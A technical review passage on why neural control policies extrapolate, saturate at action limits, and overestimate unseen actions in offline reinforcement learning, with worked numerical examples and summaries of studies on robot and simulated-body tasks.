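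Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted uncertainty rose toward the high level that would be appropriate if nothing were known about the input. They argue from this that the networks were not merely producing smaller numbers.

On unfamiliar inputs, a network's output can approach the best constant guess, meaning the single output that would do best if it had to be the same for every input. One explanation is that the signal weakens as it passes through the layers. Each layer of a trained network responds strongly to a fairly small set of patterns, the ones that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so each layer weakens the signal further. Near the output, little is left except the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these turned out to add up to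 roughly the best constant guess.

The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the constant on blurred photographs, but away from it when random pixels were corrupted. It predicted higher ages for the corrupted photographs, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore resemble a strong version of something familiar. A robot's policy could make the same kind of error if, for example, vibration in a sensor looks like the start of a fall.

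If a policy learned by copying recorded commands with squared error, the constant it drifts toward in unfamiliar states is the average command. The arm's operator pushed left about as often as right, so that average is near zero and the arm would go limp. The policy's gain would also fall, because a constant output doesn't depend on the state.

The constant can also produce extreme commands. Some policies divide the range of commands into bins and learn a probability for each bin. If the recorded commands were split evenly between full torque left and full torque right, the best constant guess gives each a probability of one half. A policy that settled on this guess and sampled its commands from it would switch randomly between the two extremes. A squared-error policy trained on the same data would instead output their average, which is zero torque.

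Kang and colleagues showed that the choice of training target can lead a network to safer outputs on unfamiliar inputs. They set a reward of 1 for labelling an image correctly, −4 for labelling it wrongly and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images got noisier, because its predictions moved toward a constant guess of about −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right label, almost never abstained.

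A reinforcement-learned policy has no recorded commands to average, so its nearest equivalent to the best constant guess would be the single command with the highest average value over the visited states. It is unclear whether policies drift toward that command. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning, Q-learning and policy gradients to future work. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) starts from the related hypothesis that a policy chooses its actions more randomly in unseen states than in trained ones, and uses that randomness as a warning signal.

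Designers can also build in a default output for unfamiliar states. The policy in *XQCfD* passes the features of the state through fixed periodic functions, so that states far from the demonstrations have representations unrelated to those of the demonstrated states. In these distant states, the policy outputs roughly uniform random commands centred on zero, which is meant to encourage exploration during further training. If a finished robot sampled its commands from such a policy, about one in ten would still exceed 0.9 in magnitude, whereas using the centre of the distribution would give a command near zero.

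### Growth or drift

Rocha and colleagues accept both results and attribute them to different conditions. In their account, a network's output diverges when it is an unlimited number and the network has few inputs and no normalization layers (which rescale the signals inside the network). The output settles when something limits it, such as a final step that turns it into probabilities, or when the input has very many dimensions, as an image does.

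Normalization layers are probably not the deciding factor, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without them. The size of the input may matter more. Rotating or blurring a picture makes it unfamiliar without pushing its pixel values out of range, whereas Xu and colleagues moved their inputs progressively further from the origin. Kang and colleagues' main theorem also covers only inputs up to a fixed length, in ReLU networks without bias terms. In these networks, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by exactly ten. If an unfamiliar pattern weakens the signal to a twentieth of its usual strength, an input a hundred times the usual size will still produce an output five times the usual size.

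This suggests that different kinds of robots will respond differently to unfamiliar states. A walking robot typically has a few dozen readings of angles and speeds, a small network and an unrestricted raw output. If a joint moves at three times the top speed it reached in training, the output seems more likely to grow and saturate than to drift. A camera-based robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, with pixel values in the normal range, is closer to the conditions in which Kang and colleagues observed drift. A robot with both kinds of input could do either, depending on which input becomes unfamiliar.

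Neither behaviour is inherently safe. Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant can be the more dangerous of the two because people are less likely to suspect it. For a humanoid that is tipping over, an average command may be as harmful as an extreme one, since recovery could require full torque in some joints.

### What tests of policies add

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learned controller. The most direct test would plot the size of a policy's commands, and its gain, against distance from the training states, but published plots of this kind are hard to find. Pleiss and colleagues came close with artificial tasks, where the policies' agreement with the optimal action fell by only about 5 percent at the furthest distance tested. That result is compatible with outputs that extrapolate linearly in roughly the right direction, or with outputs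 that drift mildly toward a constant.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that learned critics favored actions near the limits. The actions they rated highest were 94 to 99 percent of the maximum size, compared with 62 to 84 percent for the recorded actions. These were unseen actions in recorded states, so the result doesn't show what a policy outputs in unseen states.

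Comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation are easier to find, and they don't show reinforcement learning doing worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a large model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot commands, to put objects in a container with a simulated arm. One version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, after which more demonstrations didn't help. The other learned by trial and error with the PPO algorithm, after a brief warm-up on 140 demonstrations. The two did about equally well under the training conditions, but the reinforcement-learned version did 42.6 percent better with unseen objects and tables.

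The reinforcement-trained arm had the largest advantage over the imitation-trained one when the robot or the objects started in unusual positions, or when an object moved partway through the attempt. The two performed about the same with unfamiliar textures and visual noise. After a failed grasp, the imitation-trained arm tended to carry on with the task, while the reinforcement-trained arm went back and tried again.

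Wider experience probably explains much of this. During trial and error, the arm moved through more of the workspace and held its gripper at more angles than in the demonstrations, so fewer of the test states were new to it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise attributes failures of imitation to what the data cover rather than to supervised learning itself. Demonstrations include the states an expert reaches but not those the learner reaches through its own mistakes, which is why errors compound in the bound from Levine and colleagues.

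Liu and colleagues measured success, and their set-up rules out much of the behavior this section has described. OpenVLA selects each command from 256 bins that span the 1st to 99th percentiles of the commands in its training data, so it can't select a command outside that range, however unfamiliar the image. Its commands also specify how far the hand should move rather than motor torque, and a lower-level controller sets the torque at each joint.

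*VLA-RL* (2025) examines the commands themselves, again with OpenVLA in simulation. In tasks that require the hand to reach a precise point, the experts' commands clustered near the centre of the range, while those from reinforcement learning were spread fairly evenly across it. This is limited evidence that reinforcement learning produces rough control, because the comparison covers commands from training rather than from unseen states and shows only two dimensions of the command. The method also sampled its training commands at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unusual commands more frequent than they would be under the network's own probabilities, so some of the spread is probably exploration that a finished policy wouldn't need. Commands spread evenly across the range are also mostly unsaturated.

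*Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning for steering spacecraft with continuous thrust. Imitation reproduced the structure of the optimal control more closely when nothing was random, but the quality and coverage of its examples could limit it. Reinforcement learning coped better with random disturbances and sometimes found better trajectories than those in the examples. Here too, reinforcement learning had the advantage under changed conditions, but that does not establish whether its thrust commands were larger.

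Some reinforcement-learned policies may still extrapolate more steeply than imitation-trained ones. If m is the marginal value of pushing and a = tanh(u) is the command, the training signal for the raw output u is proportional to m(1 − a²). With no action penalty, the signal has the same sign for every command within the range, so u keeps growing in states where m stays positive, though more and more slowly. When a policy is trained to copy a recorded command of 0.6 with squared error, the signal vanishes when u reaches 0.69. The reinforcement-learned policy can therefore end up with a much steeper function inside its training range, and a steeper line beyond it. An imitation-trained policy could extrapolate just as steeply if its teacher used full torque, because copying a recorded command of 1 also pushes u upward indefinitely.

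## How often trained policies use the limits in simulation, and what action penalties change

In simulation, trained policies often spend much of their time at the action limits when the reward doesn't penalize force. Optimal control theory predicts this for many tasks. But the rate also depends on the training algorithm. On one walking task, changing the algorithm reduced the share of commands at the limits from 89 percent to 15 percent.

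### Policies that can only push at full strength

Most algorithms for continuous control train a *Gaussian policy*. For each motor, the network outputs a mean, and the program draws the command from a bell curve around it, so the policy keeps trying slightly different commands. Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin toss between −1 and +1, so the policy could only output full commands.

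They trained both kinds of policy on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that includes a cart with a pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped, a dog and a humanoid. In six tasks, the reward depended only on the state. The other two, swinging up the pole and walking with the humanoid, also rewarded small commands. They used four algorithms. PPO learns only from the current policy's recent attempts, SAC and MPO also reuse older ones, and DreamerV2 learns a model of the world from camera images and trains the policy inside it.

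With all four algorithms, the policies limited to full commands generally learned about as well as the Gaussian ones. The exceptions were SAC, which tended to converge too early on the cart-pole tasks, and DreamerV2, which did badly at spinning an object with a simulated finger, although its Gaussian version also struggled there. On the pole swing-up, the restricted policies balanced the pole but kept incurring the penalty for force, because they could not use small commands to hold it up.

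Full commands are enough for most of these tasks. To see whether ordinary policies use them, Seyde and colleagues plotted the commands of Gaussian policies trained with MPO. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the commands were concentrated in the outermost bins. On the pole swing-up, the policy used full commands to get the pole up and commands near zero to keep it there. On the humanoid, the pattern differed between joints and between repeated training runs, even though the reward discouraged large commands.

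Exploration complicates the comparison because a policy that always pushes at full strength reaches more states during training, which could make up for its lack of finer control. The team therefore ran a test in which the learner didn't need to explore. A student policy acted in the simulator, and a finished Gaussian policy supplied the command to copy in each state. One student was Gaussian. The other could use only extreme actions, and the program converted the teacher's commands to extremes before this student learned from them. The two students performed about equally well on every task except the humanoid.

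Seyde and colleagues conclude that the teachers were already relying on full commands. The result could also mean only that the exact size of a command has little effect on the return in these tasks, so converting it does little damage.

### How a body smooths out the switching

Constant switching between extremes ought to be fragile, since a late or noisy reading makes the policy switch at the wrong moment. Seyde and colleagues checked this in two ways. They trained both kinds of policy on versions of the cart-pole, walker and quadruped with changed mass, body shape, friction or damping, and found comparable results. They also took policies trained under normal conditions and tested them with worse sensing and slower control:

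- The controller ran at a tenth to a quarter of its normal rate.
- Sensors froze, or read zero, for five steps at a time, with a probability of 5 percent.
- All readings arrived six steps late, which is 60 to 150 milliseconds at the suite's usual control rates.
- Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 affected every reading.

The two kinds of policy again did about equally well relative to their scores under ideal sensing. Seyde and colleagues suggest this is because the robot's body acts as a low-pass filter, responding to the average of a fast-changing command and hardly at all to the individual jumps. For example, a single full push on the one-kilogram mass on its track lasts a fiftieth of a second and hardly changes the mass's speed, so three pushes forward for every push backward move it almost exactly as a steady half force would.

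This result is reassuring about bang-bang control in these simulators, but it doesn't compare rough controllers with smooth ones. Many of the Gaussian policies also used the extremes, so we would expect similar robustness. The score also leaves out heat and wear. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) warn in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that rapid full-strength switching stresses a physical machine by setting off unwanted motions, and a score based on walking speed can miss this entirely.

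### Critics that push past the limit

Some saturation comes from the way algorithms update the policy. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, trained agents to play simulated soccer with DDPG, an algorithm that shifts the policy's output in whichever direction raises the critic's value estimate. At each step the agent chose whether to dash, turn, tackle or kick, and set parameters such as dash power, which could range from 0 to 100. Within a few hundred updates, these parameters routinely left their allowed ranges. Without intervention, they would soon have reached "astronomically large values".

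The critic is a smooth function that assigns higher values to harder dashes, and its slope is still positive at 100. Nothing in the update rule keeps the policy from going past that point. Hausknecht and Stone tried three remedies and trained two agents with each.

Squashing the outputs with tanh kept them in range, but the agents ended up choosing the same action with the same maximum or minimum values at every step, and never recovered. This happened because tanh multiplies every update by 1 − a², where a is the command. At a command of 0.99 the factor is 0.02, so if a barely trained critic has driven the policy to the limit, the policy gets only a fiftieth of the correction when the critic's gradient later reverses. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) lists this weakening among the well-known drawbacks of tanh that researchers accept for convenience.

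Cancelling any update that pushed an output further past its limit also failed. Some outputs still exceeded their limits, including a dash power of 120, probably because updates to other outputs changed weights that all the outputs share. Neither agent learned to score reliably.

The remedy that worked was *inverting gradients*. For an output p between p_min and p_max, it multiplies the critic's push by

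(p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min) if the push is upward, and (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min) if it is downward.

For a motor command of 0.9 in the range from −1 to 1, an upward push shrinks to 5 percent of its size and a downward push keeps 95 percent. With tanh, both would shrink to 19 percent. If the command is 1.1, the upward factor is −0.05, so an upward push becomes a small downward one. A policy can still settle near the limit if the critic consistently assigns higher values to actions there, but it can also move away quickly. Both agents learned to score. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adopted the method for the joint angles of a humanoid, citing the same problem with tanh.

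Two agents per remedy in a single game is weak evidence, and policies that use tanh don't always get stuck at the limits. SAC also uses tanh, but it adds an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the commands random, which pulls them back from the limits. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) tested SAC on a problem much like the one-kilogram mass, in which a frictionless cart must nearly stop at a target as quickly as possible. Over ten training runs, ordinary SAC took 31.6 steps on average, compared with 30.3 for the best bang-bang controller. The fastest plan uses full force throughout, but only 32 percent of SAC's commands were 0.9 or larger in size.

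Shamass then added a training term that cancels tanh's weakening effect. The share of saturated commands rose to 99 percent, and the cart reached the target in only 2 percent of trials. The policy pushed at full strength but no longer switched direction at the right time, which is the hard part of the problem. A policy can evidently be close to a bang-bang optimum with fairly few saturated commands, and saturating nearly all of them doesn't make a policy useful.

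### Noise that piles up at the limits

Many PPO programs clip the commands instead of squashing them. If the bell curve is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the samples lie above 1, and the motor executes all of them as exactly 1. In *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017) argued that action limits bias Gaussian policies. They proposed the Beta distribution, which covers only the allowed range, and reported that it led to faster learning and higher scores with two other algorithms, TRPO and ACER.

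It is less clear exactly what is biased. The usual program computes its updates as if samples of 1.5 and 2.5 were different commands, though both are clipped to 1. In *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, Fujita and Maeda (2018) proved that these updates are still correct on average but noisier than necessary. Their version treats all samples beyond a limit as one event, which removes the extra noise and sped up learning on several simulated tasks. They also point out that a policy using a clipped bell curve can easily choose a limit with high probability by moving its mean far enough past that limit.

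In *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the mean actions PPO learned on a running task with a simulated cheetah reached magnitudes of 3 to 5, though the limits were ±1. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about three samples in 100,000 fall below the upper limit, so random noise almost never produces a gentler action. They describe a feedback loop in which actions at the limits fill the training data, the policy has little chance to learn that gentler ones work better, and the mean drifts further out.

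In five locomotion tasks, roughly 10 to 30 percent of the clipped policies' commands were beyond 0.99 in magnitude. In tasks with 38 or 61 motors, the share was about 50 percent. It fell to almost zero during training in two tasks where an arm has to reach or push something to a precise place, so clipping doesn't force saturation when the task penalizes it. Fujita and Maeda's version saturated about as often as the ordinary one, which suggests that noisy updates aren't the main cause. Distributions confined to the allowed range reduced the share to about 0 to 2 percent.

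Removing the extreme commands didn't reliably improve performance. The Beta distribution came last of six methods in Lee and colleagues' overall ranking, which contrasts with what Chou and colleagues had found with other algorithms. The best method was a bell curve cut off at the limits. Its spread shrinks as its centre approaches them, so the policy can still reliably choose a full command when the task requires one. Beta distributions are still used. *SOMA* (2026), for example, applies one to object handling by a four-legged robot to avoid a build-up of probability at the limits.

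### One task with five saturation rates

The clearest evidence that saturation can come from the algorithm comes from He and colleagues' 80-muscle walking task. They first tested for a physical cause, but 87 percent of commands were still near a limit after they removed the lag between a command and the muscle's response, and 89 percent were after they made the muscles switch on as fast as they switch off. They then changed how the algorithm generates commands and how it rewards randomness.

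PPO implementations commonly compute entropy before squashing the output. A wider Gaussian then always gives a larger entropy bonus, even if squashing sends nearly all of its samples to one limit or the other. The bonus keeps widening the noise but does not keep the mean near the centre. If the implementation computes entropy after squashing, samples bunched at a limit reduce the entropy, and the bonus pushes the mean toward the centre with a strength proportional to the average of tanh(u), where u is the output before squashing.

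| How training generated the commands | Commands within 5% of a limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, clipped | 89% | 12,389 |
| Beta distribution | 15% | 13,698 |
| tanh, entropy bonus measured before squashing | 71% | 13,829 |
| tanh, no entropy bonus | 30% | 16,011 |
| tanh, entropy bonus measured after squashing | 19% | 15,539 |

The first two rows come from a separate set of experiments, so comparisons within each group are safer than comparisons between groups. In both groups, the most saturated policies had the lowest return. The three tanh versions had the same order of saturation on a task where a simulated dog has to stand, with 46, 24 and 5 percent of commands near a limit, but their returns on that task varied too much to rank.

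This can be consistent with the finding that full commands alone solve most tasks, because the return on many of these benchmarks seems to depend only weakly on the size of individual commands. The body averages out fast switching, and where pushing harder would change the return very little, even a push in the wrong direction lowers it only slightly. Policies with very different commands can then earn similar returns, and details of the algorithm determine which of them training finds. The optimum may still be bang-bang, as it was for the cart, but a nearly flat return does little to move training toward it.

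This doesn't hold for every task. Lee and colleagues also trained policies restricted to the limits, and performance dropped severely on the two precise arm tasks and on a four-legged body called Ant. In the standard version of Ant, the reward subtracts half the sum of the squared commands. With all eight motors at full command, the penalty is 4 points per step, about equal to the best policies' total reward per step. Seyde and colleagues' results therefore differ partly because most of their rewards didn't penalize force.

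How often a policy saturates depends on the task as well as the algorithm. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* compares two methods whose saturation rates differ enormously on a humanoid maze. On the hardest maze for a four-legged body, the method that hardly saturated the humanoid has the higher rate, 61 percent against 36. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) deliberately starts from the extremes, with a coarse set of commands, and adds finer ones only where the critic's estimates suggest that they help.

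### Penalties on size and on change

Besides the penalty on size, c·a², engineers often use a penalty on change, c·(a − a′)², where a′ is the previous command.

The two penalties discourage different things. Suppose an arm needs a steady command of 0.5 to hold itself up against gravity. The size penalty is 0.25c at every step, and the change penalty is zero. If the command instead alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, the size penalty is still 0.25c, but the change penalty is c. So only the change penalty discourages shaking more than holding still, but it doesn't discourage constant full torque. It also adds a large penalty, 4c, to an emergency reversal from +1 to −1. Because the change penalty depends on the previous command, the policy and the critic need to know that command, so Seyde and colleagues added it to the state.

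The two penalties were tested separately and together on the walker and the quadruped. They made the commands smaller and smoother, as intended, but the new gaits were only slightly more robust to the sensor and control disturbances from the earlier tests. The quadruped's new gaits also scored lower on the original reward, without the penalties.

Penalties can also stop a policy from learning the task at all. In one experiment, Seyde and colleagues made rewards sparse, so that the walker, for example, received nothing until it was walking moderately well. They then subtracted half the average squared command from the reward at each step. A Gaussian policy that hasn't yet found any reward learns from this only that moving lowers its return. It learned to keep still and ended with a return of about zero, as did policies that could choose between full commands and none.

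The policies limited to full commands solved the same tasks. They received the maximum penalty of 0.5 at every step regardless of their actions, so it did not discourage exploration. Without the penalty, all three kinds of policy eventually solved the sparse cart-pole and walker tasks, and the policies limited to full commands learned fastest. Full commands can therefore be useful during learning, even though they are the commands an engineer least wants in the finished robot.

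### Constraints instead of fixed weights

A fixed weight is hard to choose because its effect depends on the task and on how far learning has got. Bohez and colleagues turned the problem around. Their method minimizes effort on the condition that the task reward stays above a level that the engineer sets. It trains one critic for the task reward, Q_r, and one for the effort, Q_c, and moves the policy toward actions that maximize

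λ·(Q_r − V) − Q_c.

V is the required value, and λ is a weight that the program adjusts during training. While the policy falls short of V, λ rises and the penalty on effort has little influence. Once the policy reaches V, λ falls and the policy starts to use less effort. The program can also learn a separate λ for each state. In tests, this stopped a simulated robot from alternating between moving too fast and too slowly during training.

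They compared this with the Control Suite's own rewards, both with and without the fixed term for gentle commands. Each cell gives the average task reward (at most 1), followed by the average command size, both over the second half of a trial.

| Task | No penalty | Fixed penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | 1.00 / 1.46 | 1.00 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.01 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.99 / 37.3 | 1.00 / 27.0 | 1.00 / 4.5 |
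| Humanoid, walking | 0.98 / 26.8 | 0.99 / 29.4 | 0.90 / 21.6 |

For standing, the constraint cut effort by more than 80 percent compared with the fixed penalty, without reducing reward. Most of the force that a humanoid uses to stand still under the ordinary reward is evidently unnecessary. For walking, the constrained policy's reward was only slightly above the required minimum of 0.9, probably because it walked more slowly. The fixed penalty slightly increased effort in walking compared with no penalty.

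A simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur, which had to walk at 0.5 metres per second or a little more, shows most clearly how hard it is to choose a weight. With the best fixed weight, it walked 0.13 metres per second too fast and had an average penalty of 251 watts, mainly for motor power. With a weight three times as large, it stood still. The constrained policy walked 0.05 metres per second too fast, with an average penalty of 143 watts. An engineer still has to pick a number for the constraint, but a minimum speed is easier to choose sensibly than a penalty per watt.

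### Away from the training states

Nearly all of these saturation rates describe states that the policies reached on their own in the simulator where they were trained. In their disturbance tests, Seyde and colleagues did give the policies readings that training had probably never produced, such as a joint sensor stuck at zero in mid-stride. But they recorded the return and not the commands, so the tests don't show whether the policies saturated more.

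He and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They pooled states from five differently trained dog policies and computed the noise-free command each policy would give in every state. For the three tanh versions, the share of commands near a limit was 40, 27 and 4 percent in the pooled states and 37, 22 and 2 percent in the states each version visited itself. Saturation was higher in less familiar states, but by about five percentage points at most, far less than the difference between the algorithms. All five policies were learning the same task, so the states they visited were probably not very different.

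Bohez and colleagues trained a version of the Minitaur policy that receives the target speed as an input, using targets from 0 to 0.5 metres per second, and then tested it at 0.6. The robot moved slightly slower than the target, and its average penalty more than doubled, from 361 to 774. The policy had learned to go faster by lengthening its stride. This worked within the training range, but at 0.6 the stride became so long that the legs began to collide. The penalty includes a term for collisions, so the increase doesn't show that the motors reached their limits.

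An action penalty may still have some effect in states that training never visited, because it can change the slope that the network extrapolates. Suppose a penalty leads the arm's policy to learn tanh(0.5s) instead of tanh(2s), where s is again the angle still to cover. If the network's output before squashing stays linear beyond the training range, the command at 172 degrees is 0.91 instead of 0.99999. The penalty also weakens the response inside the training range, where the command at 29 degrees drops from 0.76 to 0.24.

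However, a penalty can't correct the arm's response to the tilt sensor that always read zero, because training never updates that sensor's weight, whatever the reward.

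## Why unseen actions look best when learning from fixed datasets

In trial-and-error training, a policy can try the commands that its critic rates highly. If the critic has overestimated a command, the attempt earns less than predicted and training lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this check because the program has to learn a policy from a fixed dataset, such as an operator's logs, without sending any commands to the machine. The critic still has to estimate values for commands that are not in the dataset. Many of these estimates are too high, and the highest are often for commands at the limits of the allowed range.

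### How a guess becomes a training target

Each entry in the dataset contains a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Training moves the critic's output Q(s, a) toward the *Bellman target*

y = r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)).

The target adds the recorded reward to the critic's estimate of the rewards that follow, a practice called bootstrapping. Everything in the target comes from the data except π(s′), the command the current policy outputs in the next state. The data may contain no example of that command.

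Suppose five untried commands in s′ are all truly worth 10, and the critic estimates them at 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. These estimates are right on average, but the policy moves toward the command rated 13. With γ = 0.99, the second part of the target becomes 12.87 instead of 9.9. Training copies this error into Q(s, a), the value of an action that the data do contain, and the inflated value enters the targets for earlier states.

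Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the name *extrapolation error* to the critic's unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data. They note that overestimates can help a policy that is free to explore, because they lead it to try unfamiliar actions and collect data that correct the estimates. A policy learning from a fixed dataset can't collect new data, so the overestimates go uncorrected.

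Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put a bound on how the errors build up. If δ is the new error in round k of training and ζ is the total error, then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ·max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. If each round adds an error of at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the total can reach 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. This is a worst case, but a policy that seeks out the highest estimates tends toward it, because it selects the actions with the largest overestimates.

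### Doing worse than the policy that made the data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, the algorithm Hausknecht and Stone had used for their soccer agents. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same growing record. One agent produced the record by controlling the robot, while the other only learned from it. The second agent did much worse in every trial. Starting with a different policy was apparently enough to make it prefer actions that the first agent never tried.

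A more varied dataset didn't solve the problem. A critic trained on a million recorded steps from an agent with heavy exploration noise was still highly unstable. Another agent learned from a million steps recorded from an expert policy. It soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that its critic overrated, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

Kumar and colleagues found the same mismatch when they trained the SAC algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. SAC's estimated values became enormous, while its actual returns were negative. Larger datasets didn't help, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

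Comparing different kinds of data gives the most direct evidence that unseen actions are the cause. An ordinary algorithm often did well on data from a random policy but failed on data from a near-optimal one. Random data contain every sort of action, so few are unseen. Expert data are better examples to copy, but they don't show what happens after a mistake, so nothing in them corrects a critic that assigns the mistake a high value.

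### Why the preferred action is at the limit

These failures show that critics overrate unseen actions, but not that the overrated actions are large. We can expect large ones because a ReLU critic, like a ReLU policy, continues roughly in a straight line outside its data, and a sloping line over a limited range is highest at one end. Suppose the recorded commands in some state run from 0.2 to 0.6, and the critic's estimate is still rising at 0.6. If the line continues, the estimate peaks at 1, the largest command allowed. But if the estimate instead falls off on both sides of the recorded commands, the highest-rated command is among them. In a machine with several motors, an estimate that keeps rising along one motor's range is enough to send that motor to its limit.

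*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* measured this on D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings from simulated robots. The measure is the length of the action vector divided by its maximum length, so a value of 1 means every motor is at a limit. Layer normalization, shown in the last column, rescales the signals inside the critic.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-rated actions | Highest-rated actions, with layer normalization |
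|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged body, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged body, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The critics in this test learned with SARSA, which uses the next recorded action in each target instead of the policy's preferred action. The program searched for the highest-rated action separately. Extrapolation alone was therefore enough to produce the preference for the limits, without the feedback loop through the Bellman target.

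With the loop in place, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* that the highest-rated action moved to the border of the allowed range whenever the values diverged. Its size on the same measure was nearly 1, while the recorded actions were clearly smaller. Their training left out two common safeguards, a constraint on the policy and a slowly averaged copy of the critic for computing targets. The result therefore describes what happens once values diverge, which happens less often in practical programs.

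An action at the limit can still be correct. Policies restricted to full-strength actions do well on many simulated walking tasks, so some of the preference for extreme actions on Hopper may be justified. Action size alone can't show whether that preference is a mistake. The evidence for error is the gap between estimated and actual returns, which was very large in the experiments on HalfCheetah.

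### A target that runs away

In practice, the estimates sometimes grow without limit instead of leveling off as the bound above implies. Yue and colleagues trace this to a process they call *self-excitation*. An update that raises Q(s, a) also changes the critic's output elsewhere, including Q(s′, π(s′)), which is part of the target. If the target rises faster than the estimate, the error grows with every update.

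A critic with a single weight can show this. Let Q = w·a, ignoring the state, and suppose the data contain only the command 0.6 and a reward of zero at every step, so the true value of every command is zero. If w starts at 0.01, the policy chooses the largest command, 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.99w, while the estimate for the recorded command is 0.6w. Training raises w to close the gap, but this raises the target by more than the estimate. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.39, or about 1.023. After 500 updates, the critic's estimate for the largest command is more than 1,000. If the policy had stayed at 0.6, the target would have been 0.594w, slightly below the estimate, and w would have shrunk toward zero.

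For a real network, write x for a recorded state and action, and x\* for the next state together with the policy's preferred action there. Let G(x\*, x) measure how strongly an update at x moves the output at x\*. (It is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights.) For a single data point, the error grows if

γ·G(x\*, x) > G(x, x).

In the one-weight example, the left side is 0.594 and the right side is 0.36. With many data points, a matrix replaces this comparison, and training diverges if the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call its largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

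Actions at the limits satisfy this condition more easily because a ReLU network's output there depends more strongly on its weights. In one two-layer network, when the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed, the output at the distant point (4, 4) changed about 4.5 times as much. Extrapolation therefore leads the policy to choose actions at the limits, where the target is also most likely to diverge. The policy then keeps choosing the same action, because each update raises that action's value more than any other action's.

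Yue and colleagues tested the theory on a small navigation task with 100 recorded steps and no rewards, so the correct value was zero everywhere. They fitted a line to the inverse of the critic's output between updates 450 and 500 and predicted that the output would become infinite at about update 605, which is where the network broke down. On D4RL, SEEM rose together with the estimated values. However, the theory covers only the period after the preferred actions have stopped changing, and the team could not fully explain why those actions stop changing.

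### Keeping the policy close to the data

One way to break the loop is to stop the policy from choosing unfamiliar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) first trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions in each state. It draws n candidate actions from this model, lets a second network adjust each one by at most Φ, and picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. BCQ just imitates the data when n is 1 and Φ is 0, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are very large.

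BCQ was the only method in the comparison to match or beat the policy that collected the data on every test, although plain imitation did best on expert data. When BCQ learned from a demonstrator that acted at random 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise, it did far better than the demonstrator.

It did poorly on random data in Kumar and colleagues' tests, where it mostly imitated the data. Their own method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), uses a looser constraint. The policy may choose any command that appears reasonably often in the data, without matching how often it appears. If a log contains every command equally often, a policy that matches those frequencies must act at random, while BEAR can always choose the best command. BEAR learned well from random, mediocre and near-optimal data, though its performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

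Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a much simpler constraint worked about as well as the elaborate ones. They started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets, and added a term for imitation, also called behaviour cloning. In the resulting method, TD3+BC, the policy maximizes

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

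averaged over the data, where a is the recorded command and λ sets the weight of the critic.

Suppose the recorded command is 0.6 and the critic's estimate rises by 0.3 per unit of command. The slope of the objective is 0.3λ − 2(π − 0.6), which is zero at

π = 0.6 + 0.15λ.

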